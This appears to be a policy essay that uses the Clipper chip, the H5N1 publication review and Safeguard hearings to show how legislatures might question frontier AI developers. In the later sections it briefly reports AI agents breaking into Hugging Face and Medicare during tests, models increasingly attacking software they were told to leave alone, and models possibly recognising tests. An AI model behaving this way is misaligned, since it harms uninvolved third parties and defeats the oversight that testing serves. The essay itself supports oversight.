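Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, had already found a weakness in the chip. NSA staff had given him a card with a more capable version and agreed that he could publish what he learned. Most of the existing criticism was political or needed secret information to settle, so Blaze chose to study something he could test on the hardware, how the device made users send the data that the police needed. He found that a determined user could get round this safeguard with modest effort. He wrote a paper in April 1994 and sent the NSA a copy.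 Someone passed it to *The New York Times*, which put the story on its front page.

The government replied on 2 June with NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, which said that government researchers had "recognized and accepted" that a user willing to take substantial time and trouble could defeat the police feature. If so, officials had known a fact that bore directly on Leahy's question, and McConnell had left it out of his prepared statement a month earlier. He may have thought it minor. NIST pointed out that Blaze's method could delay the start of a call by 28 minutes, and that criminals could more easily buy other encryption.

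Any senator could have asked, without secret knowledge, what stopped a user from keeping the encryption and dropping the police access. Brickell and colleagues had hinted at this question nine months earlier, when they explained that publishing Skipjack would let people build compatible devices without the police access.

Clipper faded away without a decisive vote in Congress. Only AT&T made a full product with it. Blaze thinks his paper may have hastened its end, but that Clipper would have failed anyway, because a store of everyone's keys was a tempting target and because it needed special hardware just as software encryption was becoming almost free. The chip's potential buyers were also the people who would have lost some privacy. By the end of the decade, the government had also relaxed its export rules.

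### The flu papers and the closed review

H5N1 bird flu had infected about 600 people by 2012 and killed nearly 60 per cent of them, but it did not spread readily from person to person. In 2011 two research teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) altered it so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people in flu research. Ron Fouchier led the team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the one in Wisconsin. Their results might help health agencies spot a dangerous strain early, but they might also help someone make one.

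The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside scientists and other experts, whether the journals *Science* and *Nature* should publish the papers. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that the board could only advise, because it had no legal authority over publication. Late in 2011 it recommended that the journals leave out key details. In March 2012, after a private two-day meeting, it reversed itself and backed Kawaoka's revised paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6.

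The public got several partial explanations for the reversal. The board cited new evidence that knowing the mutations could help with surveillance for dangerous strains but did not elaborate, according to CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal*. Ken Berns, a board member quoted in *One Study, Two Paths*, said that redaction was unworkable because no agency would take on passing the missing details to people who needed them. Another member, Michael Osterholm, complained in a leaked letter to the NIH that the meeting had been biased towards finding a way out of a difficult situation.

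### Ninety minutes with Senator Lieberman

The Senate's homeland security committee held its hearing on 26 April, after the decision on publishing the H5N1 papers had been made. The NIH's director and the health secretary had endorsed full publication on 20 April, as The Scientist's *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Govt* reported, and *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May. The subject was not new either, since the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Appendix B* (2013) lists at least seven official statements on it between January and 20 April.

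CIDRAP's *Senate committee seeks answers in H5N1 study debate* (2012) reports that Joseph Lieberman, the chairman, was the only senator to question the four witnesses. He could follow up for as long as he liked, which members with five-minute turns cannot do.

He got the most from Paul Keim, the board's acting chairman. In the printed record, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Biological Security* (2012), Keim concedes one of Osterholm's main points, that the witnesses at the private meeting had leaned towards publication. The main witnesses were the researchers themselves, who wanted their papers published. Keim thought the board had coped with this, partly because it had questioned Fouchier closely for more than two hours.

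He was less comfortable about a classified briefing at which intelligence officials told the board that publishing the papers carried little risk and that withholding them would do political damage. He said the briefing greatly influenced the members' decisions, but "we pretty much had to take this assessment on faith". The evidence behind it was classified above the level of the briefing, so the members could not examine it. Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH's infectious disease institute, answered that he trusted the intelligence director to tell them what they needed to know.

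Osterholm's letter had already criticised the briefing, but this disclosure was valuable because the board's own chairman was now saying in public that experienced scientists had been unable to check an important part of the case. The senators could not check it in public either. When Lieberman asked what the political damage would be, Keim would say only that some international agreements on flu were fragile. The news report from CIDRAP, a research centre that Osterholm directed, gives a 2011 agreement on sharing flu viruses as an example. The printed record doesn't mention that agreement, so the reporter may have added it.

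Hearing from critics and defenders together also kept listeners from misjudging the danger based on one side's account. Fauci said many people wrongly believed the ferrets had died after catching the altered virus through the air. Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, pointed out that the virus did kill ferrets when researchers put it directly into their windpipes. He had seen no public evidence that it would be milder in people than ordinary H5N1.

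CIDRAP's report includes Fauci's remark about the ferrets but not Inglesby's reply. It also quotes Fauci as saying that in this case the balance of risk and benefit "clearly tips toward benefit". In the printed record of his spoken testimony, he describes a balance that tips towards benefit as the goal of a new government policy, not as a verdict on this case. The quotation may come from somewhere else, such as his written statement.

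The hearing had little visible effect on decisions. No witness asked for new legislation. Lieberman said the session had reassured him overall, according to a press release from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. The government had issued its policy on reviewing such research four weeks before the hearing.

### Comparing the disputes

| Feature | Safeguard, 1969 | Clipper, 1993–94 | H5N1, 2012 |
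|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders could check the claims | Largely, from physics | Partly, because Skipjack was secret | Partly; they could not check the intelligence |
| Independent experts had access | Mostly former advisers, with dated knowledge | Five reviewers for five weeks, and Blaze | The biosecurity board |
| Decision still pending | Yes | Partly; the standard existed, but few had bought the chip | No |
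| Legislature held a lever | Yes, annual funding | Perhaps, if the programme needed money | Research grants, but no control over the journals |
| Key facts safe to publish | Mostly | Mostly | Votes and procedures, but perhaps not the mutations |
| Disagreement on the proponents' side | Former science advisers | Little from officials; Blaze worked for the chip's main customer | Six of 18 voting board members |

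Three cases cannot show that a pending decision and control of the money matter most, even though Safeguard had both and came closest to defeat in Congress. Six features, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, and Safeguard had nearly all six. Large protests also preceded its hearings. Selection is another problem, because a dispute in which no outsider had access and no insider objected would probably not have become famous enough to study.

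Tracing particular discoveries to their sources is safer. The flaw in Clipper came to light because an independent researcher had a device and permission to publish, and the hearings contributed nothing. Keim made the admission at a hearing, but Lieberman knew what to ask because a dissenting insider's letter had leaked. In both cases, someone with access had found or disclosed the key information before or outside the hearing.

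### How does a frontier model score?

The answer depends on whether the model is already on sale.

| Feature | Released model | Model in testing or internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can check the claims | Partly; customers can test the product with its safeguards on | Hardly; they may not know that it exists |
| Independent experts have access | Often, if the developer agrees | Sometimes, on the developer's terms |
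| Decision still pending | No, though a company can withdraw a model it hosts | Yes, if legislators hear of it in time |
| Legislature holds a lever | Weak; Congress would have to pass a law | Weak, for the same reason |
| Key facts safe to publish | Mostly | Mostly, but the company holds them |
| Disagreement on the proponents' side | Rival executives and former staff | Mostly former staff |

The record on access is mixed. AISI got GPT-6.2 Astra before its release but not Mythos 5.1. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI. By comparison, the Skipjack reviewers had about five weeks to study a single algorithm, and its designer was there to explain it.

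Disclosure is also uneven. AISI publishes many of its results, but the American testing centre has stopped doing so, and OpenAI has withheld the logs of the Hugging Face attack.

Many people from the AI industry disagree in public, but seldom about the facts of a particular model. Anthropic and Meta, for example, want different laws. Former employees such as Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon have warned of catastrophe, but they may know little about models built since they left. The H5N1 dissenters were more useful to a committee because they had attended the meeting in dispute.

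By these measures, a hearing about a released model is likely to resemble Lieberman's, which came late and did more to inform people about procedure than to change it. A hearing about an unreleased model could affect a decision, but only if somebody outside the company already knows enough to ask about the model.

### Why a model is not like a missile system

The most obvious difference is that frontier AI systems are privately owned. In 1969 the defence secretary could hardly refuse to appear before the senators who would vote on his budget, whereas AI developers raise their own money. The H5N1 dispute is a closer parallel on this point. Daniel Gerstein of the Department of Homeland Security warned Lieberman that the new policy covered federally funded research, while private money was funding more and more work in biology.

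Customers can discipline a private developer, as they did with Clipper, but they may be happy with a product whose development endangers other people. Clipper's drawbacks fell mainly on the people who bought it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Medicare, however, the victims had not chosen to take part in the tests.

Models also change much faster. The first Safeguard hearing took place five months before the Senate vote, and the design hardly changed after Nixon's announcement. At OpenAI's pace in autumn 2026, the company could produce two new models in five months. Blaze's finding applied to a design fixed in hardware, but a witness who describes a weakness in an AI model may hear that the company has already replaced that model. The committee then has to ask whether the new version has the same weakness and who has checked.

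The third difference is that nobody can calculate a model's behaviour from basic science. Herbert York could explain from physics why decoys would work in space, and others could see he was right without launching one. Developers know how they built and trained a model, but they have to run it to find out how often it will attack software it was told to leave alone. In AISI's tests, that rate rose sharply from one OpenAI model to the next. The institute's specialists had also wrongly expected every model released in 2026 to fail its hardest cyber test.

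AI is much easier to test, though. Nobody in 1969 could fully test Safeguard against radar blackout, whereas AISI could cheaply repeat its hardest test a dozen times. A committee studying AI should therefore give more weight to people who have run the model than to eminent scientists who reason about it from general principles. It should also ask, as York did, how closely the test resembled real use, especially since a model may recognise that it is being tested.

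### Discussing danger without giving instructions

Some facts about a frontier model would help an attacker, such as the steps of a working cyberattack, a method for getting around a model's safeguards, or anything a model has written about making a dangerous virus. A public hearing goes out live, so nobody can take back a careless answer. But legislators rarely need these details to judge whether a company acted responsibly.

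Lieberman's hearing is a good model in this respect because the witnesses could debate the policy without having to disclose specific mutations. They discussed the votes, the conflicts of interest, the risk of a laboratory accident and how often the NIH funded such work (10 of 381 outside grants and contracts raised concern, seven of them on influenza). They also disagreed about whether the government should ban specific experiments. Inglesby wanted it to consider such limits, while Gerstein thought that someone would always find a way to get past a fixed limit.

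| Subject | Suitable for a public session | Better kept for a closed one |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous ability | Success rate, number of runs, cost, what help the model had | The steps and tools it used |
| Safeguards | How long testers needed to get round them; whether the company has fixed the fault | The method, and any weakness still open |
| An incident | When staff noticed, who could have stopped it, whom they told | Flaws in the victim's systems, until repaired |
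| The decision to release | Who approved it, when, and on what evidence | Usually nothing |

Publishing rates can sometimes do harm. Suppose that testers need 20 hours to get round a model's safeguards on one dangerous subject and 20 minutes on another. Publishing both figures would show attackers where to start, while publishing only the average would hide the weak spot from both attackers and legislators. The company could give the committee both figures in private and publish them after it has fixed the fault. Inglesby wanted the NIH to describe its ten worrying projects without identifying the scientists, so that others could learn what had caused concern and how people had reduced the risk. A committee might ask AI developers to describe incidents in a similar way.

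Secrecy doesn't always protect what it is supposed to. The government kept Skipjack secret partly so that nobody could build a compatible device without the police-access feature, but Blaze found a way to evade that feature without learning how Skipjack worked.

A legislative committee that cannot see secret material can ask someone independent who has seen it whether it would change the committee's conclusions. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) provided this kind of check on encryption policy after the Clipper dispute. Thirteen of the study's 16 members had security clearances, and they concluded that people could debate the policy reasonably without classified information. They thought secrets often mattered to particular operations but not to the general picture.

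That conclusion won't hold for every dispute. In the H5N1 case, the claim that publication would add little risk was close to the centre of the argument, but it rested on secret evidence. Keim could not vouch for it because the board had not seen the evidence either. If an AI company tells senators that its proof of safety is too dangerous to publish, they should ask which independent evaluator has examined it and call that evaluator to testify.
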